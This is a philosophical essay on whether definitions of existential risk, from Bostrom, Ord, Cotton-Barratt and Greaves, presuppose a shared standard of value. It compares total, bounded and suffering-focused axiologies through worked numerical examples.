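# Whether Humanity Has a Shared Ethical Goal That Definitions of Existential Risk Can Presuppose

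## Why the definition of existential risk needs a standard of value

An existential risk is a risk of an existential catastrophe, an event that ends humanity early or permanently destroys most of what its future could be worth. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *Existential Risks* (2002) applied it to threats that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Nuclear war, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence are common examples. "Humanity" in this literature usually means Earth-originating intelligent life rather than the species *Homo sapiens*, so descendants who had evolved or re-engineered themselves into a different species would still count.

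The definition mentions both survival and worth, and worth, unlike survival, is not obviously a matter of fact. People disagree about what makes a future good, and some critics conclude from this that the concept of existential risk rests on an ethical goal that humanity does not share. Philosophers and risk researchers dispute whether the concept needs such a goal.

### Extinction and dictatorship

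Suppose an engineered virus kills every human being next century and no other intelligent life takes their place. An observer can class this as an existential catastrophe knowing only that nobody is left and that the end came early. "Early" needs a definition, since humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, takes it to mean before technological maturity, his term for productive power and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. Whether a civilisation has reached that level is a question for engineers and economists.

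One regime could take over the world and keep control forever without ending humanity. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes a version in which advanced technology makes an oppressive government permanent and most future people live in very low-welfare conditions. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, calls such an outcome an unrecoverable dystopia, a world with its civilisation intact but with "little or no value". An investigator who knew every fact about the regime would still have to weigh that future against the ones it displaced. Someone who values political freedom above everything will find nearly all the value gone, but someone who counts only contentment may disagree if the regime keeps its subjects drugged and cheerful.

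This contrast is slightly less sharp in Bostrom's own scheme. He defines two of the four classes of catastrophe he lists in 2013, extinction and permanent stagnation, by "purely descriptive criteria". A dictatorship that permanently blocks technological progress therefore counts as stagnation, whatever its other merits or faults. But one that reaches technological maturity counts as a catastrophe only if it is "dismally" flawed, meaning that it allows only a small part of the value humanity could otherwise have realised. Bostrom acknowledges that deciding whether it is requires a value judgement.

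Bostrom's extinction class also once depended on a value judgment. In 2002 he treated it as an implicit assumption that being alive is not worse than not existing. If Schopenhauer was right that non-existence is better, a collective decision to stop reproducing would not have counted as a disaster. The 2013 paper drops this assumption and counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even one that is fairly benign according to some theories of value, so the label no longer guarantees that the event is bad.

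Bostrom compares the resulting concept with "democracy". We can tell that a jar of sterile pebbles is not a democracy without any political philosophy, but we can't classify some real states without taking a position on what democracy requires. Existential catastrophe likewise has easy cases, such as the virus, and hard ones, such as the technologically mature dictatorship.

### Parfit's comparison

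The best-known reason for including the dictatorship, even though it kills far fewer people than the virus, comes from a comparison near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984). Parfit considers three outcomes, each worse than the one before: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He asks whether the difference between the first and second outcomes is greater than the difference between the second and third.

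With eight billion people alive, going from peace to the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion, and going from there to the total war would kill another 80 million. Parfit thought most people would therefore call the first step the greater, but he believed the second was very much greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. The survivors of the 99% war might have descendants throughout that time, and the total war would remove that possibility.

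Bostrom later estimated the loss at no fewer than 10^16 lives of normal length, based on a population of one billion lasting a billion years. That is more than a million lives for every person now living. The comparison assumes that the survivors of the 99% war recover. If a small population instead lived at subsistence level until humanity died out, the war would belong on Greaves's list of catastrophes without extinction, along with the dictatorship.

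Parfit expected two groups to accept his verdict. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would regret the happiness that never comes about. Others see little value in the mere sum and care about what the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and progress towards a just world community, whose highest achievements probably lie ahead. The two groups therefore agree about extinction, but nothing in the argument makes them agree about dictatorship. If a regime kept trillions of people happy while abolishing science, art and justice, the utilitarians might consider it a fair success, while the others might consider it close to total ruin.

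### Ways of valuing a future

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others, and by how much. The size of the differences matters because definitions of existential catastrophe refer to losing most of the future's value, and a ranking alone can't determine what counts as "most".

One way to give the phrase a meaning is through gambles. *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 essay from the research organisation Forethought, assigns extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. It places other futures in between using expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An even chance of extinction or the best feasible future has an expected value of 0.5. Someone who thinks this gamble is better than the certainty of the dictatorship therefore thinks the dictatorship forfeits more than half of what was possible.

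People with different axiologies will answer differently. On the total view, an outcome is as good as the sum of well-being in all the lives it contains, so twice as many equally good lives are twice as good, without limit. Forethought puts the number of galaxies humanity could affect at 20 billion. On this view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would therefore achieve one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future.

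On a bounded view, the value of a future cannot exceed some ceiling, however large the future is. Another of Forethought's gambles compares a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed good society confined to our solar system. The gamble is better on the total view, because a near-best future would be so much larger than one solar system. The guaranteed society is better on a bounded view with a modest ceiling, because its value is already close to that ceiling. If the ceiling is extremely high, though, a bounded view has much the same practical implications as the total view.

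Bounded views also face an objection from Parfit. He considered the position that, within any period, there is an upper limit to the value of adding good lives but no limit to the badness of adding suffering. Suppose one person suffers terribly for every ten billion who live well, and the population grows at that ratio. The good approaches its limit while the bad keeps increasing, so at some size the population becomes worse than no people at all. Parfit found this absurd and concluded that the limit on the good should be rejected. A defender can instead limit the bad as well, but Parfit thought this implausible because more uncompensated suffering always seems to make things worse.

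Suffering-focused views give strong priority to reducing suffering over creating happiness. Greaves notes that these views are less likely to support the conclusion that premature extinction would be bad, and that some people have similar doubts because of what humans do to other animals. But she expects even these doubters to find the idea of existential catastrophe useful, and to count a permanent totalitarian takeover as one. For them the two examples are reversed, with the dictatorship as the clear case and the quiet disappearance of humanity as the doubtful one.

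### Bostrom's choice of standard

Bostrom wrote in 2013 that a risk is "a prospect that is negatively evaluated", so its seriousness, and even whether it is a risk at all, depends on the standard used to evaluate it. One possible standard is a utility function, a numerical scale that represents a particular agent's preferences over outcomes. That suits an adviser whose duty is to a particular decision maker, but it would be a strange standard for humanity's prospects, because the overthrow of a dictator's regime would count as the catastrophe by his preferences. Bostrom instead chose an "ethically warranted assignment of value", because he was asking what the priorities of a society or a person *ought* to be.

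He then declined to say which assignment is warranted. Moral philosophers hold conflicting theories, and he would not "attempt to adjudicate any foundational axiological disagreement". For simplicity, he worked with one class of theories, on which people's lives usually have significant positive value, the values of separate lives add up, and a life's value does not depend on when it occurs or whether the person already exists. He added that one could relax these assumptions.

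They are still close to the total view, as critics have noted. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, Beard and Torres (2024) trace Bostrom's perspective to total utilitarianism combined with transhumanism, the view that humanity should use technology to transcend its biological limits. They point out that even utilitarians disagree about total utilitarianism. For example, the philosopher Jan Narveson favoured making people happy but was neutral about making happy people. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the dominant approach to existential risk does not represent the values of most people. They consider this undemocratic, and philosophically tenuous in a field that so often refers to humanity as a whole.

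This criticism applies mainly to the figure of 10^16 lost lives and the case for treating existential risk as an overriding priority, which both depend on the additive assumptions. The wording of the definition depends on them much less. It refers to humanity's potential for "desirable future development" without specifying what is desirable, so a reader who rejects the total view can apply a different axiology. The stagnation class limits this choice, because it counts a stable, modest world that never approaches technological maturity as a catastrophe by stipulation, even if the reader would welcome such a world.

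### Three meanings of "shared goal"

Whether people must agree on the standard of value in a definition of existential risk depends on what "shared goal" means, and the phrase has at least three meanings. An actual shared goal is one that people now agree on. A reflective shared goal is one they would agree on after enough information, argument and time, even if they disagree widely today. A correct goal is right whether or not anybody ever agrees on it, and is shared only in the sense that it applies to everyone.

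Bostrom has a thought experiment that shows how actual agreement differs from other standards of value. A fully reliable genie offers humanity any future it wishes for. He argues that even if everyone could settle on a single wish, one serious existential risk would remain, the risk of choosing unwisely and getting a dismally flawed future that had looked like the best of all. If actual agreement set the standard, a unanimous choice could not be mistaken, so the risk presupposes either a correct goal or a standard based on what people would have endorsed on reflection. A forum post on Ord's definition, *Are existential risks just about humanity*, also leaves room for people to agree and be wrong, since it reads humanity's potential as the ability to bring about or protect "whatever turns out to be of value".

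A correct goal in the full sense requires moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Moral anti-realists deny this. In 1984 Parfit regarded the question as open. Sceptics argue that people don't all agree about ethics, as they do about mathematics, and he conceded that only a theory that resolved the disagreements would refute this argument. Against the sceptics he offered the case of a person who wants above all to survive and will die under a falling rock unless he moves. That person undeniably has a reason to move, so reasons for acting exist, and some of them may be moral reasons. The example doesn't establish realism, because the person's reason could depend entirely on his wish to live. Parfit also thought that some moral questions might have true answers and others none. In that case a correct standard might condemn the dictatorship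 without settling whether a galaxy of happy people is better than a planet of them.

A definition can refer to a correct goal even if people don't agree on what it is. "The largest prime factor of this thousand-digit number" picks out one number even if nobody knows which and everybody guesses differently. Disagreement about axiology is therefore not enough to show that definitions of existential risk presuppose an agreement that is missing. An anti-realist can add that there is no correct goal to refer to, so only agreement, actual or reflective, could supply the standard. A more practical critic can grant that a correct goal exists but object that we can't use it to classify the dictatorship if nobody can identify it. This critic can also point out that the prime factor is different because everyone accepts the same test for a right answer. Cremer and Kemp's charge that the field is undemocratic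 concerns who may set priorities in humanity's name, so it would stand even if the researchers' values were correct.

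## What the main definitions mean by humanity's potential

The best-known definitions of existential catastrophe refer to the value of the future without listing what makes a future good. As Greaves observes, most of the literature defines such a catastrophe as a loss of humanity's "potential". Potential is always potential for something, so the definition needs some standard for what makes a future good. The word can also mean either what humanity could achieve if it tried or what it will probably achieve, and one of these can fall sharply while the other stays high.

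### Bostrom's two schemes

In 2002 Bostrom described existential risk as one kind of "terminal" risk, meaning a risk that would annihilate its targets or cripple them for good, radically reducing their potential "to live the sort of life they aspire to". A lifetime prison sentence is terminal for one person, genocide for a people, and an existential risk for humankind. Bostrom thus judged the loss by the aspirations of those at risk. That works well for a prisoner, who can tell us what he had hoped to do with his life, but it is harder to apply to humankind, whose members aspire to different lives and mostly do not exist yet.

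The same paper divided existential risks into four classes. A "bang" is a sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life continues but never develops into posthumanity, a stage at which technology has taken people far beyond present human capacities. In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arrives but covers only an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value.

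Bostrom recognised that nobody can identify shrieks without knowing what is desirable, though he thought some scenarios would qualify on most reasonable interpretations. Other scenarios qualify only on particular interpretations. If "desirable" gives special weight to people now alive, many of whom would very much like not to die, then even a smooth transition to a fully developed posthuman world eighty years from now would be a shriek, because nearly all of them would be dead by then. He called this a profound axiological problem and did not try to resolve it.

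The 2013 paper replaced posthumanity with technological maturity and drew the classes again:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because civilisation collapses for good, collapses and recovers in an endless cycle, or levels off far below the maximum.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way, for example by giving way to machines that have no conscious experience.
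- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity in good shape but later ruins its prospects.

Bostrom calls the criteria for flawed realisation and subsequent ruination normative, in contrast to the descriptive criteria for extinction and stagnation. An observer with no opinions about value could therefore classify every catastrophe before humanity reached maturity, but not those from then on, because applying the terms "flawed", "good shape" and "ruin" requires a judgement about value.

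Bostrom does not make existential catastrophes bad by definition, so anyone who wants to show that they are bad needs a further premise about how much value the lost future could have contained. In section 3.4 of the 2013 paper, he uses the phrase "astronomical axiological potential" for this quantity. "Axiological" means having to do with value, so humanity's axiological potential is the value its future could realise, whatever value turns out to be. Someone who cares about happiness and someone who cares about knowledge can both believe that this quantity is astronomical.

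The phrase leaves open what has value but assumes that there could be an astronomical amount of it. On views that put a modest upper limit on value, a few good centuries on one planet might realise nearly all the value possible, and "astronomical" would be false. The phrase also doesn't predict that the potential will be realised, so a pessimist can agree that the future could be astronomically good and still expect it to contain more misery than happiness.

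### How neutral technological maturity is

Bostrom values technological maturity as a means to other ends. Mature technology would let a civilisation collect far more matter and energy by settling space, and get more out of each unit. On this argument, technology is useful for very different goals, as money is.

This kind of wealth doesn't help with everything people want. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres (2015) notes that for transhumanists, fulfilling our potential has to do with becoming posthuman. Anarcho-primitivists might instead locate it in the hunter-gatherer life that humanity abandoned about 12,000 years ago. Others would measure progress by happiness, as Bhutan does, rather than by economic output. Torres concludes that no "facts of the matter" could settle what potential means. The examples don't establish that, since one side of a disagreement may be mistaken,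 but they do show that technological maturity is not a step towards everybody's idea of a good future.

Bostrom could reply that a mature civilisation could still choose to live by hunting and gathering, while a civilisation stuck at that level would have no other choice. This should satisfy people who value that way of life for itself, but it will not satisfy those who think humanity does better without a mature civilisation's power, or who expect that a civilisation able to remake the galaxy would eventually do so.

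Measuring maturity raises a smaller difficulty. A civilisation that does everything nearly as well as physics allows is mature by any measure. One that has abolished disease and ageing but can't leave the solar system is close to the maximum in medicine and far from it in transport. Its overall distance from the maximum depends on how much weight each capability gets, and engineering expertise provides no basis for choosing the weights.

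Greaves describes how a writer can replace part of an evaluative definition with descriptive wording that, given the writer's own beliefs about values and facts, picks out the important cases. People with other beliefs will think the wording doesn't match the important cases. Bostrom's criterion of technological maturity is descriptive in this sense. We can apply it, at least roughly, without a theory of value, but Bostrom needed one to choose it.

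Earth-originating intelligent life could also reach maturity even if everyone now alive were killed. Torres imagines that the first mind copied from a brain into a computer belongs to a religious extremist. The copy multiplies, and its descendants become far more intelligent than we are, kill all human beings, settle the cosmos and live happily. Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and has all the technology it could want, so whether this is a catastrophe depends only on how we judge the quality of the new civilisation. Torres proposed defining the victims of an existential catastrophe as the present population, or any future population "that we care about". The massacre is an existential catastrophe under that definition, which still requires a value judgement, but about whose future matters.

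### The dictatorship with a slight chance of escape

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) kept the reference to value but changed how to measure the loss. They began by imagining a totalitarian regime that uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts thousands of years, until a supervolcano makes farming impossible for decades and everyone dies. If existential catastrophe meant extinction, the eruption would be the catastrophe, although the takeover did the worst damage. Bostrom's definition handles the case better, because it implies that the takeover destroyed humanity's potential.

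They then gave humanity a slight chance of escaping. Bostrom's definition does not clearly settle whether this version of the takeover is an existential catastrophe. Denying that it is one leaves out exactly the kind of event the concept is meant to cover. But if we call it one and humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent after all. Cotton-Barratt and Ord traced the problem to treating potential as either present or absent. They proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value".

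Suppose a free future is worth 100, a future under the regime is worth 0, and humanity had an 80% chance of a free future before the takeover. The expected value was then 80. If the chance of escape is 1%, the takeover reduces the expected value to 1, which is a catastrophe whatever happens next. If the regime later makes escape impossible, the expected value falls from 1 to 0, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this as a second existential catastrophe. If humanity escapes instead, the expected value rises from 1 to 100. They call such a gain an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

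In this example, the first catastrophe destroys 79 units of expected value and the second destroys 1. Both qualify as existential catastrophes because the definition uses fractions, and each destroys nearly all the expected value left at the time. The term therefore doesn't measure how much value a catastrophe destroys, which anyone deciding which of two catastrophes to prevent would still need to know.

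### Whose values count

Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" to mean "whatever it is we care about and want in the world", but they don't say who "we" are. They say "value" works in the same way as "desirable future development" in Bostrom's definition.

In the online discussion after *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* was announced, a reader raised a similar worry that the definition shifts the whole problem onto the slippery word "value". Someone replying on behalf of the two philosophers explained that value was "deliberately subjective". They said that which events are catastrophes depends on the moral framework, which seemed appropriate, but that the definition is not tied to any particular framework. A commenter pointed out that some believers in the Rapture might welcome a new world war.

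On one interpretation, "we" means whoever is speaking, just as "here" means wherever the speaker is. The believer and an atheist could then use the same definition and classify the war differently without contradicting each other, so the definition doesn't require a shared goal. But if the atheist says the war would be an existential catastrophe, the believer learns something about the atheist's values but gets no reason to help prevent the war.

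If "we" means everybody now alive, the definition requires an actual shared goal, or at least some method of combining the goals people have. If "we" also includes future people, then the more thoroughly a regime indoctrinates later generations, the less of a loss its takeover becomes. A regime that raised every child to love it would, after a few generations, rule a population that wanted nothing else. Judging the future by present values alone avoids this problem, but then any change in values will look like a loss, including changes that later generations would rightly regard as moral progress.

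Cremer and Kemp describe the definitions based on expected value as more abstract versions of Bostrom's "techno-utopian" ones, but the 2015 definition mentions neither technology nor growth. An anarcho-primitivist could adopt it unchanged and conclude that industrial civilisation is an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp's criticism is stronger against the values that researchers supply when they apply the definition.

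### Ord's undefined potential

Five years later, Ord returned to the language of potential in *The Precipice*, which defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Losing that potential, in his account, means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". Greaves explains that Ord left out a separate mention of extinction because he considered it superfluous, since extinction would itself destroy humanity's potential.

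Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* collects the passages in which Ord says that the destruction of humanity's potential can be complete or nearly complete. A permanent collapse still counts if some very minor kinds of flourishing survive, or if there is a remote chance of recovery. The dictatorship with a slight chance of escape therefore counts by stipulation. Ord leaves the threshold vague, requiring only that most of the potential is gone and very little remains.

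He is equally open about having made "a deliberate choice not to define" how potential depends on the futures available to us. According to Greaves, an endnote on page 301 of the book considers two possible definitions: the value of the best future that remains possible, and the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible policy. Ord came closer to the second in a 2019 talk, where he described our potential as "what we could achieve if we pass the precipice" and keep striving for a better world. The precipice is his name for the present period of high risk.

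Ord is clearer about the source of value. *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes him explaining that he includes humanity in the definition because, as far as we know, only humans are "responsive to moral reasons and moral argument", and so can work out which course would be best and choose it. The effects of human action on other animals also count towards the value of what we achieve. Ord's standard is what is best, which may differ from what anyone wants.

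The difference matters for what Ord calls desired dystopias. His examples include worlds where people never recognise some important form of harm or injustice, and worlds where people deliberately replace themselves with machines that cannot feel, without realising how much less valuable the machines are. The people who create such a world get what they wanted, but Ord still counts it as an existential catastrophe. Under the 2015 definition, which he co-wrote, it might not count, because that definition treats value as whatever "we" care about and want. The two definitions agree only if "we" excludes the people making the mistake, or if "want" means what they would want after correcting it.

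Ord also differs from Bostrom on technological stagnation, which Bostrom defines as a catastrophe. Convergence Analysis quotes Ord's view that permanently giving up further technological progress would be a catastrophe if our potential greatly exceeds the current state of civilisation. An anarcho-primitivist can accept this claim but deny that our potential is that much greater. Ord compares giving up progress to parents choosing not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may lock in a terrible outcome for the child's whole life.

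The comparison also suggests a distinction between losing potential and wasting it. A well-educated adult who does nothing with her education still has the abilities it gave her. Convergence Analysis argues that humanity could likewise keep its potential forever and never use it well, and that this would not be an existential catastrophe. The distinction largely disappears if we define catastrophe by the loss of expected value. An event that made humanity almost certain to squander its opportunities would destroy most of the expected value, even if every opportunity remained open.

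Ord's later paper *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* keeps the book's wording but adds that the destruction must be irrevocable. He would leave the choice among the remaining good futures to a long reflection once humanity is safe.

### Greaves's three readings of potential

Ord's two candidates and the expected value of the future give Greaves three readings of "potential" to compare. She rejects both of Ord's.

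On one reading, humanity's potential is the value of the best future still possible. Potential could then fall but never rise, since a future that has become impossible stays impossible. Greaves doubts that it would ever fall, because physics allows a minute chance that a quantum fluctuation will restore an extinct humanity down to the last atom. If so, the best future remains possible even after extinction, and our potential is undiminished. We might exclude such fanciful possibilities by considering only "live" ones, but a possibility is live only if its probability is high enough, so the definition would then depend on the probabilities it was meant to avoid.

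In her other objection, which doesn't depend on exotic physics, she gives Cotton-Barratt and Ord's dictatorship about a 1% chance of falling. The best possible future is still available, so on this reading humanity has lost none of its potential, even though it will almost certainly live under the regime for the rest of its existence.

Ord's other candidate is expected value on the assumption that humanity acts as well as it can. Greaves objects that many of the scenarios people worry about are catastrophes because we don't expect humanity to act well in them. Humanity includes the dictator, so if it acts as well as it can, he will resign and hold elections. On that assumption, the takeover hardly reduces expected value.

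A defender could say that "humanity" means the regime's subjects, who cannot escape however well they act. The takeover would then count as destroying humanity's potential, which is the result the defender wants. But before the takeover, the future dictator was one of the people whose best conduct defined that potential, and the defender would need a reason to exclude him once he won. It would also be hard to decide whom to exclude when there is no single wrongdoer, as in an arms race that the participants could end by cooperating.

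This leaves expected value, with no assumption about good behaviour. Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, is theoretically equivalent to expected value, and that leaving the word out of the official definition would be less confusing.

Her proposal has a drawback for anyone who wants the definition to capture missed opportunities. Suppose the best future is worth 100 and has a probability of one in a thousand, and that humanity will otherwise settle for a future worth 1. The expected value is about 1.1. An event that rules out the best future reduces it to 1, a loss of roughly 9%, which is too small to count as an existential catastrophe. If potential is instead measured by the best possible future, the same event destroys 99% of it. Two people who agree on all values and probabilities can therefore disagree about whether a catastrophe has happened, because they measure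 potential differently.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord noticed this difference and preferred their own definition. They read Bostrom's definition as comparing our situation with the most optimistic potential we could reach, so that failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe. They found this unnatural because, if life never arises on a planet where it might have, we would normally call that missed good fortune rather than a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

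### Greaves's test

Greaves expresses her definition as an inequality. With the notation slightly simplified, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X]).

The value function V assigns a number to each complete way the world could go, and E[V, p] is its expected value under the current probabilities, p. The probabilities given that C happens are p_C, and those given that humanity immediately and painlessly goes extinct are p_X. The left side is the expected value that C would destroy. The bracket on the right is the expected value that painless extinction would destroy, which Greaves uses to measure what humanity's future is worth. The fraction of this value that an event must destroy to qualify is α. She suggests 90%, but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

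Suppose the current expected value is 100 and painless extinction would leave 20, perhaps because wild animals would live on. Humanity's future is then worth 80. If α is 90%, an existential catastrophe has to destroy more than 72 units, and if α is 50%, more than 40. A dictatorship that left an expected value of 40 would destroy 60, so it would be an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold but not at the 90% one. Adding 1,000 to the value of every possible world would change none of these results, because the test uses only differences in value and so doesn't need a natural zero point.

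The choice of α matters most if many likely futures are of middling value. If likely futures were instead either extremely good or comparatively worthless, most events would be clearly above or below any reasonable threshold. The Forethought essay *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that such a split would justify focusing exclusively on existential risk, a focus the essay opposes.

### Causing a catastrophe and discovering one

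The phrase "given that C happens" has two meanings, and a case that Greaves calls Secret Lock-in shows the difference. A dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people have good reason to hope it will succeed. In fact, powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent, but only its inner circle knows. The event to classify is D, the public's discovery of the truth.

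Suppose that before the discovery, people's evidence supports a 10% probability that the regime is permanent. If a permanent regime is worth 0 and a temporary one 100, the expected value is 90. One way to calculate the probabilities given the discovery is conditioning, which means revising them as one would on learning that the discovery had happened. When people find convincing evidence that a regime is permanent, it usually is, so the 10% rises to nearly 100% and the expected value falls to nearly zero. Under conditioning, the discovery therefore counts as an existential catastrophe.

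Imaging instead moves the probability of each world without the discovery to the worlds that would result if the discovery happened. Finding out that a regime is permanent does not make it permanent. Probability therefore moves from worlds with a permanent regime to worlds in which people discover the truth, and from worlds with a temporary regime to worlds in which people find convincing but misleading evidence. The probability of permanence stays at 10% and the expected value at 90, so the discovery is not a catastrophe. The takeover, when described as permanent, is still a catastrophe, because the probability of permanence under p_C is then 100%.

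Greaves prefers imaging, though not strongly. She doubts that counting the discovery as a catastrophe would lead anyone to waste resources on preventing it. Anything we could do to make the bad news less likely would plausibly also make good news about the regime less likely.

The same difficulty came up in the 2015 discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. A commenter argued that learning of a comet on course for Earth would itself count as a catastrophe, because it would sharply reduce our estimate of the future's value. A respondent replied that the definition uses objective probabilities to avoid this result, since the comet's path is the same before and after an astronomer sees it. Asked where objective probabilities come from, the respondent suggested averaging the estimates of many hypothetical observers, or imagining one observer who is well informed but not perfectly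 so.

Greaves considers a more developed version of this idea, which uses the chances in our theories of large-scale events. President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". An estimate like that could describe the political situation correctly even if physics had already determined the outcome. But there are many such theories, from biology to social science, and it is unclear which should set the probabilities. She therefore leans towards evidential probabilities, which reflect how strongly the evaluator's evidence supports each possibility. In 2002 Bostrom had relied on subjective probability, so he counted the first atomic test as an existential risk because some people had feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. This later proved physically impossible.

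Evidential probabilities also have a problem with catastrophes that everyone already knows about. If a permanent regime took over in 2010, the evidence in 2023 already includes the takeover, so supposing that it happened doesn't change the probabilities. Greaves suggests judging the event by the evidence available before it occurred. These disputes are all about p, and two people with exactly the same values could disagree about them.

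### Permanence and the benchmark of extinction

The inequality doesn't require the loss to be permanent. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, who live in constant torture and die without descendants. After 2200, life returns to normal. With enough victims, the episode could reduce expected value by as much as premature extinction would, and so satisfy the inequality. She regards the case as unrealistic and thinks it may be useful to exclude it, because the catastrophes people worry about depress value across the whole future. Her preferred definition therefore refers to the *permanent* loss of a large fraction of expected value. This makes the concept more focused, but two equally bad events may now be classified differently because of when the harm occurs.

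She also doesn't say whose value function V is. The probabilities in her definition vary between evaluators because people have different evidence, but she treats V as fixed. She includes humanity's effects on animals in the value of its future and excludes only what would happen with or without us, such as the pleasures of aliens we never meet. Within those limits, any axiology that can assign numbers to worlds could supply V.

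The inequality works as intended, however, only if V makes extinction bad. Someone might expect the future to contain more misery than happiness, and value it at −80 and painless extinction at 0. The bracket on the right side is then −80, and with α at 90% the whole right side is −72. An event that changes nothing destroys 0 units of value, which is greater than −72, so the test classifies it as an existential catastrophe. Painless extinction raises value by 80 units, which counts as a loss of −80. This is less than −72, so extinction does not qualify.

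Greaves openly assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad and uses it as the benchmark for other events. People who reject this assumption would need a different benchmark, and she expects its details to depend on why they don't consider extinction bad. For someone whose reason is the harm humans do to other animals, she suggests counting only the intrinsic value of human lives and asking how much of it extinction would destroy.

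## How one event is classed under three moral views

Greaves's test works with any axiology that assigns numerical values to futures, so people with different axiologies can apply it to the same event and get different answers. Suppose humanity has three possible futures: expanding into space (probability 0.5), living comfortably on Earth without ever developing further (0.3), or dying out early (0.2). These probabilities and the values below are invented for illustration.

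In the event to classify, permanent stagnation becomes certain, perhaps because all governments make an irreversible agreement to end dangerous research and space travel. The event removes the chance of expansion, but also the risk of early extinction. With α at 0.5, it is an existential catastrophe if it destroys more than half of the expected value that immediate, painless extinction would destroy.

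| | Total view | Bounded view | Suffering-focused view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of expansion | 1,000 | 10 | −100 |
| Value of stagnation | 10 | 9 | −10 |
| Value of early extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value before the event | 503 | 7.7 | −53 |
| Expected value after the event | 10 | 9 | −10 |
| Expected value destroyed | 493 | −1.3 | −43 |
| Half of what extinction would destroy | 251.5 | 3.85 | −26.5 |
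| Result of the test | Catastrophe | Not a catastrophe | Not a catastrophe, but the test no longer works |

### The total view and the bounded view

On the total view, the event destroys 98% of the expected value, so it would qualify even with α at 90%. The stagnant world may be pleasant for everyone in it. The loss is the good lives that never come about, and the example understates how many there could be. Bostrom estimated 10^16 lives for a billion years on Earth. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) cites his estimate that a civilisation that settled the stars could support at least 10^32. That is 10^16 times as many, whereas the example makes expansion only 100 times as good as stagnation.

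Someone with a bounded view could agree about the total wellbeing in each future but deny that value rises in proportion to it. *Beyond Existential Risk* expresses one such view as V = f(W), where W is total wellbeing and f always rises but never passes a ceiling. One example of f is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which levels off at 1. If V = 10 × tanh(0.147 × W), a total wellbeing of 1,000 has a value of almost exactly 10, and a total of 10 has a value of about 9. Giving up an even chance of expansion then lowers expected value by only 0.5, while removing a 20% risk of extinction raises it by 1.8, so this person would consider the event good news.

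The disagreement depends on r, the share of expansion's value that stagnation would secure. If expansion has a value of 1, expected value is 0.5 + 0.3r before the event and r after it, so the event destroys 0.5 − 0.7r. This loss is more than half of the prior expected value only if r is below about 0.29. With α at 90%, r would have to be below about 0.05. The total view in the example puts r at 0.01 and the bounded view puts it at 0.9, so each view classes the event the same way at either threshold. Someone who put r at 0.5 would consider the event a loss but not a catastrophe.

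The classification also depends on the probabilities. If the chance of expansion were only 1% and the chance of stagnation 79%, expected value on the total view would start at 17.9. The event would reduce it to 10, a loss of 7.9, which is less than half. A total utilitarian who had thought expansion this unlikely would therefore agree that the event is not an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom's definition refers to a drastic loss of potential for "desirable future development", so someone with the bounded view can deny that it covers a stagnant world worth 90% as much as expansion. His list of four classes does cover that world, because its criteria for permanent stagnation are descriptive. Someone who holds the bounded view but follows the list must call the event an existential catastrophe that improves humanity's prospects. Greaves points out that disagreement about values will appear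 under any definition. People may agree on which events are existential catastrophes but disagree about how bad they are, or agree that such catastrophes are terrible but disagree about which events qualify. She thinks neither is clearly better for discussion.

### When a ceiling makes no difference

The example puts a ceiling only on the value of humanity's future. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill think it more natural to put the ceiling on the value of the whole universe, which probably contains a vast number of other civilisations (*No Easy Eutopia*, Forethought). Humanity could then change the total only slightly, and a short enough stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight. If the curve relating wellbeing to value is nearly straight over the whole range that humanity can affect, a hundred times as much wellbeing adds nearly a hundred times as much value. Guaranteed stagnation is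 then a catastrophe on the bounded view as well.

Tarsney and Thomas prove results of this kind for several axiologies that do not simply add up the value of separate lives. One is average utilitarianism, on which a population's value is the average welfare of its members. They imagine ten billion people, each with a welfare of 1. We could raise them all to 2, or create new people with a welfare of 1.5. Raising everyone brings the average to 2, while adding new people can never bring it above 1.5, however many we create.

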